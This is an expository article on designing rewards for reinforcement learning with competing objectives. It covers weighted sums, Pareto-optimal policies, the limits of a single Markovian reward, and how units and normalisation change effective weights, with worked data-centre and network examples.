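# Reward design for reinforcement learning with competing objectives: tuning by trial and error and what practitioners report

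## Rewards, returns and competing objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action, the program's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Engineers have used the method to control robots, play board games and allocate computing resources, and in each case someone first had to write a formula for what counts as doing well.

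The reward formula is hard to write when the program has several objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a power plant, whose operator wants to generate electricity, supply irrigation water to the farms downstream and prevent floods. Storing more water protects the farms in summer but raises the risk of a flood. The program still learns from one number, so the designer has to decide how much flood risk to accept to keep the fields irrigated.

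### The basic vocabulary

A policy is the rule a program uses to choose an action in each situation. For a program that sends requests to servers, "always pick the server with the shortest queue" is a policy. Training usually produces a policy that is harder to interpret, a neural network that takes the state of the queues as input and outputs a choice of server.

The reward function is the formula that gives the learner a number at each step, for instance minus one for every second that a request waits. Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the return, the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the return from step t onwards as

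G = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. After 17 steps it counts for 0.84, so the learner has a mild incentive to hurry. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

The discount factor changes the relative weight of competing objectives when their effects arrive at different times. Suppose a policy switches off a server. This saves energy immediately, but the queue may not grow until fifty decisions later. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for that later delay counts for about 61% of its undiscounted value, and at γ = 0.95 for about 8%. Published schedulers use both values. *Adaptive, Efficient and Fair Resource Allocation in Cloud Datacenters* (Kumari and Mishra, 2025) specifies 0.95, and *SCALE* (2026), which describes a system for assigning workflow tasks to servers,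 uses 0.99.

The discount factor and the learning rate are hyperparameters, settings that the designer fixes rather than ones the learner learns. The learning rate governs how far each update moves the policy. Kumari and Mishra tried four learning rates on the same scheduler. The total reward settled near −66.5 at a rate of 0.01 and near −72 at 0.0001, while training became unstable at 0.1. A disappointing policy may therefore result from the reward or the hyperparameters, and the policy's behaviour may not show which.

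A task metric is the measure the designer uses to judge the trained policy, and it may differ from the reward. In *SCALE* the goal is a short completion time. The reward for each assignment is a term that approaches 1 for fast execution and 0 for slow execution, minus a penalty for communication between servers. Maximising the return is aligned with the goal but "not strictly equivalent" to it, because the penalty can favour a slower server closer to the data. The formula also has an energy penalty, whose weight is zero in the experiments. Designers accept such gaps because the average completion time of a run is known only at its end, and a learner improves faster with a reward at every step.

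Shaping takes that idea further by adding reward for intermediate progress so that the learner finds good behaviour sooner, but it can backfire. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing program that gets a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Murphy also reports a remedy that Ng, Harada and Russell proved correct in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′. The program then gains a bonus by moving towards the ball and loses it by moving away, so circling gains nothing and the best policy stays the same. If a shaping term lacks this form, the designer has to balance it against the real objectives as if it were another objective.

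### A scheduler with four objectives

In a hypothetical data centre with ten identical servers, a scheduler receives requests from many users and decides which server handles each one and in what order. It can also switch servers off. The operator judges the scheduler on latency (the time from a request's arrival to its completion), throughput (requests completed per second), energy, and fairness (no user waits far longer than the others).

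Energy and latency conflict because an idle server still draws power. Kumari and Mishra's energy model uses illustrative figures of 100 watts at idle and 200 watts at full load. If requests keep all ten servers busy half the time and power rises linearly with load, each server draws 150 watts and the cluster draws 1,500. Packing the same work onto six servers and switching off the other four keeps the six busy five-sixths of the time and reduces the total to 1,100 watts, a saving of 27%.

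Requests wait longer when servers are busier. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and random service times at a single server, average latency equals the average service time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. Average latency is therefore twice the average service time at half load and six times at five-sixths load. Moving from the first load to the second cuts the operator's power bill by about a quarter but triples latency.

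Throughput and fairness conflict in a different way. Suppose two users share one server and both always have requests waiting. The first user's requests take one second each, and the second user's take ten. A scheduler that always runs the shortest request first completes 110 requests in 110 seconds, all from the first user. If it alternates between the two users, it completes 20 in the same time, ten for each. A reward that counts completed requests is therefore 5.5 times as high when the scheduler never serves the second user.

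Some pairs of objectives don't conflict in this way. Running short requests first also tends to lower average latency, and a badly run cluster can often improve on every objective at once. Kumari and Mishra report that their scheduler had lower latency, lower energy use and fewer dropped jobs than three other learning methods. Designers have to trade one objective against another once such improvements run out.

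### Reward vectors and weighted sums

A reward function can keep K objectives separate by returning a list of numbers, (r1, r2, …, rK), one for each objective. Hayes and colleagues define the multi-objective problem this way, as does *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Discounting and adding up each entry separately gives a vector of returns, but these vectors do not always rank policies. If one policy has better latency and another has better energy use, neither vector is larger in every entry, so a standard learning algorithm has no single quantity to maximise.

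Most designers get round this with a weighted sum:

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wK·rK

Each r on the right is a reward term, and each w is its weight. Because the return is a sum, weighting the terms at every step gives the same return as weighting their totals at the end of the run.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) has about the smallest useful case, a server-cluster reward of the form −(w1 × queue penalty + w2 × energy penalty). The queue penalty is the number of waiting jobs per server, which stands in for latency. Kumari and Mishra's scheduler, which picks the next job to run from a queue, has five terms:

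| Term | Weight | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | 0.25 | 1 minus the job's latency as a share of the longest tolerable latency |
| Priority | 0.25 | The job's priority score times (1 minus its latency) |
| Energy | 0.20 | Minus a constant times the job's energy use |
| Fairness | 0.15 | Minus a constant times the variance in resource use across active jobs |
| Dismissals | 0.15 | Minus half the number of jobs dropped |

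Kumari and Mishra set these weights by hand and note that the right values depend on the application. A shared network might put more weight on fairness, a real-time system on priority, and a system that cannot accept data loss on dismissals. Latency affects the reward both directly and through priority, so its influence is greater than its nominal weight of 0.25 suggests. The abstract lists throughput as an objective, but no term measures it. Fairness has a term, but the charts of results show only latency, energy, dismissals and total reward, so no measurement supports the claim that the scheduler is fair.

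### Pareto-optimal policies

A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy matches it on every objective and beats it on at least one. For example, suppose the ten-server cluster receives 250 requests per second, each needing 20 milliseconds of service on average. The three policies compared here all keep up with the arrivals and treat users alike, so only latency and power distinguish them. The numbers follow from the arithmetic above.

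| Policy | Average latency | Power | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: spread requests over all ten servers | 40 ms | 1.5 kW | Yes |
| B: pack requests onto six servers, switch off four | 120 ms | 1.1 kW | Yes |
| C: pack requests onto six servers, leave four idling | 120 ms | 1.5 kW | No |

Nobody should choose policy C, because policy A uses the same power and is three times faster, and policy B is as fast as C and uses less power. The definition does not rank A against B, so an operator with impatient customers can reasonably choose A, and one with a tight power budget can reasonably choose B.

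Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal depends on which other policies are available. A policy that runs eight servers, with a latency of about 53 milliseconds at 1.3 kilowatts, would join A and B as Pareto-optimal without displacing either. A policy that achieved 40 milliseconds at 1 kilowatt would displace both A and B. The full set of Pareto-optimal policies is the Pareto front. A designer who sets weights is in effect trying to pick one point on it, although in some problems no choice of weights will select certain points.

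Real results have the same structure, though they are sometimes described differently. Under the heaviest load, Kumari and Mishra's scheduler has lower latency than two simple rules, shortest-job-first and round robin (22 units against about 32), and uses less energy (38 kilowatt-hours against about 44), but its dismissal rate is higher (0.09 against 0.08). These figures contradict their claim that it beats the simple rules "across every metric", and neither the scheduler nor these two rules are better on all three measures. A data centre that must avoid dropping jobs might reasonably keep one of the simple rules.

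A total score hides the trade-off between latency and power. If latency is measured in hundreds of milliseconds and power in kilowatts, with weights of one-third and two-thirds, policies A and B both score −1.13. A designer who reads only the score cannot tell a fast cluster that uses a lot of power from a slow one that uses little.

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations, one of which is that most systems have several costs to minimise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observed that system owners often lack a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and that training on one metric tends to reveal others that also need protecting. They advised reporting the total for each reward term and examining each group of users separately, since a good average can hide a user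 whom the system serves badly. A longer follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), includes the same obstacle and gives examples. A robot's operators want speed, low energy use and little wear as well as success at the task, and a recommender system has to balance engagement, revenue, cost, diversity and fairness.

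### Design by trial and error

Knowing that A and B are both defensible does not tell a designer which weights will produce either of them. Most find out by trying, a way of working that 92% of respondents reported in a survey by Booth and colleagues (2023). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that hand the job to language models, describes the loop as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour, revising the reward and repeating as needed. For a reward with several terms, the proposal itself breaks into three decisions, which makes six steps in all:

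1. Choose the terms. The designer decides that the scheduler's reward will contain latency, throughput, energy and fairness, and picks a formula for each. Fairness might be the variance in waiting time between users, or the waiting time of the worst-served user.
2. Scale them. Latency comes in milliseconds and power in watts, and adding the raw numbers would let the choice of unit decide which one dominates.
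3. Weight them. The designer guesses at numbers that express how much each objective matters.
4. Train. The learner runs with this reward until its policy stops improving or the computing budget runs out.
5. Inspect. The designer looks at the task metrics, ideally one by one, and at what the scheduler does with actual requests.
6. Revise. If one user's requests never run, the designer raises the weight on fairness, or changes the formula, and trains again.

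Hayes and colleagues call tuning weights by trial and error a "semi-blind manual process". The designer stops at the first policy that seems acceptable, having seen only the few trade-offs produced by the weights tried so far, and untried weights may produce a much better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods that hand this work to a language model, and most of their reward functions are still weighted sums. In these methods, each extra round tends to improve the results less, probably because later rounds mostly adjust the coefficients and leave the structure of the reward unchanged.

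## What a weight does and which trade-offs weights cannot select

Tuning by trial and error often means changing the coefficients, or weights, on the objectives. Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective adds to the total score. If a policy loses one unit of objective 1, its score falls by w1, and objective 2 has to improve by w1/w2 units to make up the loss. The ratio w1/w2 is therefore an exchange rate, the most of objective 2 that a policy can lose for one more unit of objective 1 without lowering its score. Only the ratios between weights affect how policies rank, so doubling every weight doubles every score but leaves the ranking unchanged.

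In the data-centre example, weights of one-third per 100 ms and two-thirds per kilowatt give the ten-server and six-server policies the same score. At those weights, saving 100 ms offsets half a kilowatt of extra power. Going from six servers to ten saves 80 ms and uses 0.4 kW more power, which is the same rate.

A weighted sum trades one objective against another at the same rate at every level. Cutting latency from 1,100 ms to 1,000 ms adds as much reward as cutting it from 140 ms to 40 ms, although users might notice only the drop to 40 ms. Hayes and colleagues point out that a constant rate makes sense when the objectives have market prices. Electricity at a fixed tariff comes close to this case. A constant rate makes less sense when a contract fines the operator once latency passes 100 ms and pays nothing for improvements below that. The rate also depends on the units used for each objective.

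A designer can sometimes work out a weight by deciding what the weighted term should be able to outrank. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes the training of search agents, programs that look up documents before they answer a question. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 1 for its answer, plus 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress that also runs from 0 to 1. The bonus never exceeds 0.25, so a fully correct answer always beats a completely wrong one, however good the wrong answer's search was. The bonus can still reverse the order of two attempts whose answer scores differ by less than 0.25, so the researchers tried several coefficients on 3,840 saved attempts and counted how often each one reversed the order of two answers. They knew the ranges of both terms and had a firm rule about which result had to win, but an operator trading latency against energy rarely has such a rule.

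### From a target to a weight

People usually know what outcome they want, not what exchange rate. Suppose the operator wants the lowest power use that keeps average latency under 50 ms. The right weights depend on how much latency each extra server saves. The data-centre model gives the answer directly if the scheduler keeps a fixed number of servers on:

| Servers on | Latency | Power | Exchange rates at which this policy scores best (kW per 100 ms) |
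|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 ms | 1.1 kW | below 0.2 |
| 7 | 70 ms | 1.2 kW | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 8 | 53 ms | 1.3 kW | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| 9 | 45 ms | 1.4 kW | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| 10 | 40 ms | 1.5 kW | above 2.0 |

The operator needs nine servers, which requires a rate between 1.2 and 2.0. If the two weights sum to 1, the weight on latency has to lie between about 0.55 and 0.67. This range comes from the differences between neighbouring rows and can't be worked out from the 50 ms target alone. The ninth server cuts latency by about 8 ms and adds 0.1 kW, while the tenth adds the same power but cuts latency by only 5 ms. On a real cluster nobody has this table in advance, and the designer has to train a policy to fill in each row.

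Changes in the weight also have uneven effects. Doubling the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.19 to 0.21 switches on a seventh server and cuts latency from 120 ms to 70 ms. Hayes and colleagues similarly warn that, in power production, doubling the weight on output need not double the output.

The result can change even if the weights stay fixed. At a rate of 0.8, the best policy runs eight servers, with a latency of 53 ms. If traffic grows from 250 to 300 requests per second, the best policy at the same rate runs nine servers, with a latency of 60 ms. The operator may have wanted latency to stay at 53 ms, but the reward contains only the rate and no latency target.

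In the reservoir example, a government should decide the trade-off between floods and irrigation. Hayes and colleagues object that hand-tuned weights leave this decision to an engineer, who has to guess both what the government prefers and how the learned policy will respond to the weights.

### A compromise that no weight selects

Every policy in the server table wins at some exchange rate, because each added server saves less latency than the one before. Without such diminishing returns, some Pareto-optimal policies may never win. Suppose a designer faces a different problem, with two objectives scored from 0 to 1 and only three policies available:

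A = (1, 0), B = (0.4, 0.4), C = (0, 1)

All three are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same situation. B is Pareto-optimal because neither A nor C matches it on both objectives. It is also the only one that achieves anything on both, so many people would choose it.

With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w), which is 0.4 whatever the weight. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so B never has the highest score.

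When a designer raises w from 0.49 to 0.51, the best policy switches from C, which achieves nothing on the first objective, to A, which achieves nothing on the second. Smaller steps only locate the switch more precisely, so the designer could easily conclude that no compromise exists.

If B instead scores (0.7, 0.7), its weighted score is 0.7 at every weight, so C wins when w is below 0.3, A wins when w is above 0.7, and B wins in between. B can now win because it lies above the straight line from A to C, along which the two scores add up to 1. At (0.4, 0.4) it was below that line. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that no linear weighting favours a policy in a concave region of the Pareto front, where the front curves inwards between neighbouring policies.

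### Mixing policies at random

The example overstates the case against weights if the designer can choose between policies at random. Tossing a coin before each run, and using A on heads and C on tails, gives an average of (0.5, 0.5) over many runs, which beats the original B on both objectives. If only averages matter, B is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so it isn't a problem that a weighted sum can't select it. More generally, Hayes and colleagues report a 2009 proof that random mixtures of the policies that weights can select are enough to match everything on the Pareto front.

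However, half the runs of the coin-toss policy return (1, 0), the other half return (0, 1), and none returns (0.5, 0.5). Such one-sided outcomes may be unacceptable. Patients would probably object to a treatment plan that chose their medicines at random, as Hayes and colleagues note, and residents of a town below a dam would object to any policy with a chance of emptying the reservoir.

A weight also cannot single out the balanced mixture, which uses A or C according to a fair coin toss. If the designer uses A with probability p and C otherwise, the average is (p, 1 − p). At w = 0.5 this scores 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p, so the balanced mixture ties with always using A and with always using C. At any other weight, A or C alone is best. A designer who wants the balanced mixture has to train A and C separately and add the coin toss afterwards.

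### Per-run and average preferences

Whether the coin toss is better than B depends on when the designer applies the preference. Suppose the designer judges a result by its worse objective, so that (x, y) is worth min(x, y). This rule is a utility function, a formula that turns a list of returns into one number. It is non-linear, because no constant exchange rate reproduces it. If G is the list of returns from one run, u the utility function and E the average over runs, there are two ways to apply it:

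- An average preference takes the average returns first and then applies the utility function: u(E[G]).
- A per-run preference applies the utility function to each run and then takes the average: E[u(G)].

| Policy | Average preference | Per-run preference |
|---|---|---|
| B, which returns (0.4, 0.4) every time | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 0 |

The average preference favours the coin toss and the per-run preference favours B. The two can disagree only if the preference is non-linear and results vary between runs. A weighted sum gives the same value whether it is applied before or after averaging, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The order also makes no difference if every run has the same result.

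Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commute. One route takes 20 minutes on half the days and 40 on the others, another always takes 32, and the commuter has 35 minutes to get to work. If the employer cares only about average punctuality, the commuter can take the first route, which averages 30 minutes. The steady route is better if the employer fines each late arrival. In medicine, the preference should usually apply to each run, since a patient may get only one course of treatment.

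Per-run preferences are difficult for standard learning algorithms, which add the reward just received to an estimate of future reward from the current situation. If the designer cares about the minimum across objectives, an extra unit of one objective may be worth a lot or nothing, depending on what the run has already collected, so the algorithm cannot value the future separately from the past. Average preferences pose a different problem. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, found that a common multi-objective algorithm does not reliably learn the best policy when chance affects the outcome.

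### Fairness at each step and over a run

A similar problem of timing arises when a designer rewards fairness at every step. One common measure is Jain's index, which Jain and Chiu, in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. If n users receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, the index is

J = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

in the form that *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) gives. It equals 1 when everyone receives the same amount. Its minimum is 1/n, as *A Mood Value for Fair Resource Allocations* (2017) notes, so for two users it cannot fall below 0.5.

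Suppose a scheduler serves two users over two steps:

| Service to the two users | Index at each step | Index of the totals |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), then (0, 10) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (10, 0), then (10, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (5, 5), then (5, 5) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

In the top row, the users take turns and end up with equal totals, yet the index is at its minimum at both steps. In the middle row, the second user gets nothing, and the index at each step is the same as in the top row. A reward that adds up the index step by step therefore gives the same total for turn-taking and starvation. If the server can handle only one user per step, the index is always 0.5, so the fairness term has no effect on what the scheduler learns, and raising its weight does not help.

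If the server can split its time within a step, the same reward is higher for the bottom row than for the top one. The scheduler may then keep switching between users, even if each switch wastes time and the users care only about their totals.

One remedy is to compute the index on running totals and reward the change at each step. The index starts at 0, and serving the first user raises it to 0.5, which earns a reward of 0.5. Serving the second user next raises it to 1 and earns another 0.5, while serving the first user again earns nothing. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the index for the whole run. The learner has to observe the totals, because otherwise the same action would earn different rewards in situations that look the same.

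The designer still has to choose the period over which service should be fair. A scheduler that serves one user on Mondays and the other on Tuesdays is perfectly fair over the two days but as unfair as possible on each day. Jain and Chiu also designed the index to be independent of the total amount shared, so (1, 1) scores as high as (10, 10). Throughput therefore needs its own term, and the designer must again choose how to weight throughput against fairness.

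### The dispute over a single reward

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter for reinforcement learning as a whole. The field usually starts from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Murphy observes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

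In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment could produce the abilities that make up intelligence. A squirrel that minimises its hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts and remember where it hid them. They wrote that one reward can represent weighted combinations of competing objectives, and they treated multi-objective learning as a special case whose solutions do not usually generalise.

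Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists can also handle a single reward, but a method built for a single reward cannot handle a list. They argued that weighted sums miss the concave regions of the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic preference, in which one objective always comes first and the next only breaks ties. A learner that receives only the total also has no basis for adapting when priorities change.

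Vamplew and colleagues have the better argument about competing objectives. Silver and colleagues are right that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but people often want something other than a weighted combination. This does not refute Silver and colleagues' larger hypothesis about intelligence, which Vamplew and colleagues accept for some abilities, including imitation.

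Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a single reward can express. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They then ask when a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the latest step, ranks everything in the same order. They prove that such a reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five conditions:

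- Completeness: for any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: a designer who prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, and does not reverse it.

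Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate independence, as the server table illustrates. If the operator wants the lowest latency that keeps average power at or below 1.2 kW, seven servers (70 ms, 1.2 kW) are better than eight (53 ms, 1.3 kW), which exceed the limit. But suppose the cluster uses six servers (120 ms, 1.1 kW) on half the days. Combining six with seven averages 95 ms at 1.15 kW, and combining six with eight averages about 87 ms at exactly 1.2 kW. Both combinations are within the limit, so the operator now prefers the one with eight. Independence rules out this reversal. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such goals can fall outside their account of goals and purposes. An operator with a real power budget could equally conclude that the account is too narrow.

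Strict priorities violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Continuity requires that some crash risk be small enough to accept for an earlier arrival. Most passengers accept such risks in practice, but a designer who puts safety strictly first does not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward function cannot encode goals with incomparable or incommensurable values. Values are incomparable when the designer neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, which completeness rules out.

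Turn-taking violates the fifth condition because the preference between the two users depends on the previous step, with it being better to serve whichever user was not just served. This violation is easier to repair because the first four conditions are enough to guarantee a reward if it can depend on the whole history. The designer can set the reward for each step to the change in utility it brings. The running-total version of Jain's index works this way.

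Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked when a Markovian reward can reproduce a designer's complete ranking of policies in a multi-objective problem. They proved that if any such reward exists, a weighted sum of the original rewards also works. Except in degenerate cases, Markovian rewards therefore cannot rank policies lexicographically, by their worst-performing objective or by the number of thresholds they meet. Markovian rewards also cannot express most forms of risk aversion, such as preferring a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing.

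This appears to contradict Silver and colleagues, who wrote that a single reward can represent risk-averse preferences. But the environment in *Reward is enough* can respond to the entire history, and so can its reward. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. With that distinction, the results of Bowling and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate sort the preferences as follows, leaving degenerate cases aside:

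| What the designer wants | Can one reward rank every policy correctly? |
|---|---|
| A constant exchange rate between objectives | Yes, with a weighted sum |
| A non-linear preference about each run, such as equal service within it | Yes, if the reward can depend on the run so far |
| A non-linear preference about averages over many runs | No |
| A limit on an average, such as a power budget | No |
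| Strict priority for one objective | No |

The last three rows are less of an obstacle in practice than they look. A large weight on safety has the same effect as strict priority if every difference in safety between policies is big enough to outweigh any possible gain on the other objectives. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by using a single reward as an approximation.

### What a designer can find

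A full ranking is also a demanding standard. Skalse and Abate note that a suitable reward always exists if the designer wants only one particular policy to come out best, and that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current situation. Even the original B has such a reward, which gives 1 for each action B would take and 0 for any other. But a designer who could write that reward would already have B and would not need to train anything. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter standard because learners in complex problems seldom reach the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training produces.

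Other constructions have similar requirements. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward for a task exists and build it if it does, but they require a finite environment that the designer knows precisely. Bowling and colleagues describe a procedure that builds a reward from a designer's preferences, provided the preferences are consistent and the designer can state them. The operator who wants latency under 50 ms has neither a precise model of the cluster nor a complete set of preferences.

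*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) separates problems where converting several objectives into one is impossible from those where it is infeasible or undesirable. No weights can select the original B. The operator can use weights to select the nine-server policy, but has to search for the right ones.

The search may also end too soon. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage quickly and smoothly. Engineers in the earlier study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

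## How units and normalisation change the effective weights

Two terms with the same written weight can differ greatly in influence, because the exchange rate between them depends on their units. Suppose a designer wants a network controller to care equally about throughput and latency, and writes

r = 0.5 × throughput − 0.5 × latency

Throughput runs from 10 to 100 Mbit/s and latency from 0.01 to 0.2 seconds, and each has a weight of 0.5. Across these ranges, the throughput term changes the reward by 0.5 × 90 = 45 and the latency term changes it by 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, a ratio of about 470 to 1. A throughput gain of 0.19 Mbit/s is therefore enough to offset a rise in latency from its best value to its worst.

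If the designer records latency in milliseconds instead, the latency term spans 95 and dominates by about 2 to 1, even though the network and the written weights have not changed. To keep the original trade-off, the designer would have to divide the latency weight by 1,000.

The effective weight of a term is its actual influence on learning, which depends on its written weight, its units, its range and how often it occurs. Only the range the learner encounters matters. If every policy it tries keeps latency between 50 and 60 ms, the latency term varies by only 5, and throughput dominates again.

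### Rare events, discounting and moving ranges

How often a reward term occurs can affect its effective weight as much as its units do. Suppose a scheduler earns 0.1 at every step and loses 50 whenever a server crashes, which happens about once in 1,000 steps. The penalty is 500 times as large as the reward, but it averages only 0.05 per step, half as much as the steady reward. If the learner updates its policy after every 100 steps, about nine updates in ten contain no crash and give it no information about crashes. When a crash does occur, the penalty is five times the sum of the other rewards in that update.

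Discounting also shifts the balance between a single penalty and a steady reward. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 at every step has a discounted total of 10, so an immediate penalty of 50 is five times as large. At γ = 0.999, that total is 100, twice the penalty. A designer who raises γ to make the learner plan further ahead therefore also makes the penalty for a crash matter less relative to the reward for routine work.

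Ranges also change during training. Latency may vary between 10 and 200 ms while the policy is poor, and between 10 and 20 ms once it has learned to avoid queues. The span of the latency term then falls from 95 to 5, although its weight has not changed. *SAW* (2026) gives an example in which a language model was learning to call software tools and the reward weighted correctness and format equally. The correctness reward levelled off quickly, while the format reward kept changing.

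### Fixed ranges

The simplest remedy is to rescale each term by a range that the designer knows in advance:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

After normalisation, both terms in the example run from 0 to 1. With equal weights, a 90 Mbit/s change in throughput counts as much as a 190 ms change in latency, or about 2.1 ms per Mbit/s. The designer has still set an exchange rate, but indirectly, by choosing the ranges. Setting the maximum latency to 400 ms instead of 200 ms would roughly halve the influence of latency.

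Fixed ranges fail when values fall outside them. A latency of 2 seconds during an overload scores about 10.5 on a scale that should end at 1, so one bad moment outweighs everything else in the reward. The designer can cap the scale at 1, but then 0.3 seconds is penalised as heavily as 3 seconds, and the learner gains nothing by making an overload less severe.

A ratio can serve the same purpose as a known range. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (Li, Benosman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the machines that label packages in an Amazon warehouse. Slowing the machines prevents congestion on the conveyors downstream, but slowing them too much leaves packed items waiting. The warehouse recorded congestion as a percentage and the backlog as a count of packages. The researchers expected the larger numbers to dominate the reward and destabilise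 training, so they converted the backlog to a rate, (packed − labelled) / packed, over a rolling window. A short window makes the rate noisy, and a long one makes it insensitive to the controller's actions, so they set the length at the 95th percentile of past transit times.

Even with both terms as percentages, equal weights did not work best. A weight of 0.1 or 0.3 on the backlog gave stable learning, with estimates that improved as the training data grew, while 0.5 or more gave less stable policies. Li and colleagues explain that downstream congestion affects the whole system more. Two percentages can also vary by different amounts. Converting to percentages loses information too, since a 10% backlog may be 10 packages on a quiet night or 1,000 at the busiest hour.

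The best of three learning algorithms raised the estimated long-term reward by 22.97% over the existing controls and cut the average slowdown by 3.18%. Much of the second figure comes from one of the five training runs, which cut slowdown by 9%, while the other four cut it by less than 2%. Both figures come from held-out historical records, not from a live trial. The first measures the weighted reward, so it does not show how much congestion or backlog changed. Li and colleagues did not train a controller on the raw count, so the benefit of rescaling is untested.

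### Running minimum and maximum

A designer who does not know the objectives' ranges can normalise using the lowest and highest values seen so far. *PHaul* (Pueyo, Camps-Mur and Catalan-Cid, 2024) does this for a wireless backhaul network, which carries traffic between mobile cells and the wired network. The agent chooses a path for each cell's traffic. Its two objectives are the share of demanded traffic that the network carries and fairness between cells, measured with Jain's index.

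Both measures already run from 0 to 1, but the researchers could not know in advance how close to 1 either would get. They rescaled each one as

x′ = ((x − min) − (max − x)) / (max − min)

which gives −1 at the lowest value seen and 1 at the highest. The reward is (1 + g) × throughput′ + (1 − g) × fairness′, where the operator picks g between −1 and 1 to favour one objective or the other.

This formula can magnify trivial differences. If the share of traffic carried has so far stayed between 0.70 and 0.72, that gap of 0.02 fills the whole scale from −1 to 1. If a bad choice of paths then carries only 0.10 of the traffic, the same gap shrinks from 2 points on the scale to about 0.06. At the first observation, the minimum equals the maximum, so the formula is undefined.

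The reward for a given choice also changes as new extremes appear. PHaul's agent tries up to 300 path assignments for each snapshot of traffic, and the extremes reset with each one. The agent does not receive the extremes as input, so it cannot detect when the scale has changed.

In simulated networks of 20 to 60 nodes, PHaul carried up to 36% more of the demanded traffic than random path choice and up to 17% more than a greedy rule. It improved fairness by up to 20% and 13% respectively. However, these comparisons set g to 1 or −1, which gives one objective a weight of zero. They show that the agent can learn either objective alone, but not that rescaling balances the two.

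### Standardisation

Standardisation divides by the typical spread, so a single extreme value usually distorts it less:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an algorithm standardises only the total reward and the reward terms vary independently, each term's correlation with the learning signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. A term with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore has ten times the correlation.

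Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a program that chose among 50 options and received three rewards. All three depended on the quality of the chosen option, but their random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The noisiest reward had the most influence although it was the least informative, and the program learned the other two slowly or not at all. When the researchers standardised each reward separately, the program learned all three.

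They found a similar imbalance in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more, and one model raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It sometimes stopped writing Japanese altogether. With each reward standardised separately, the scores ended at 0.69 and 0.66. Means and standard deviations computed in advance from an older set of texts worked almost as well, which suggests that a reasonable scale matters more than constant recalculation. Those statistics differ between sets of texts, though, so a designer cannot safely reuse them on another set.

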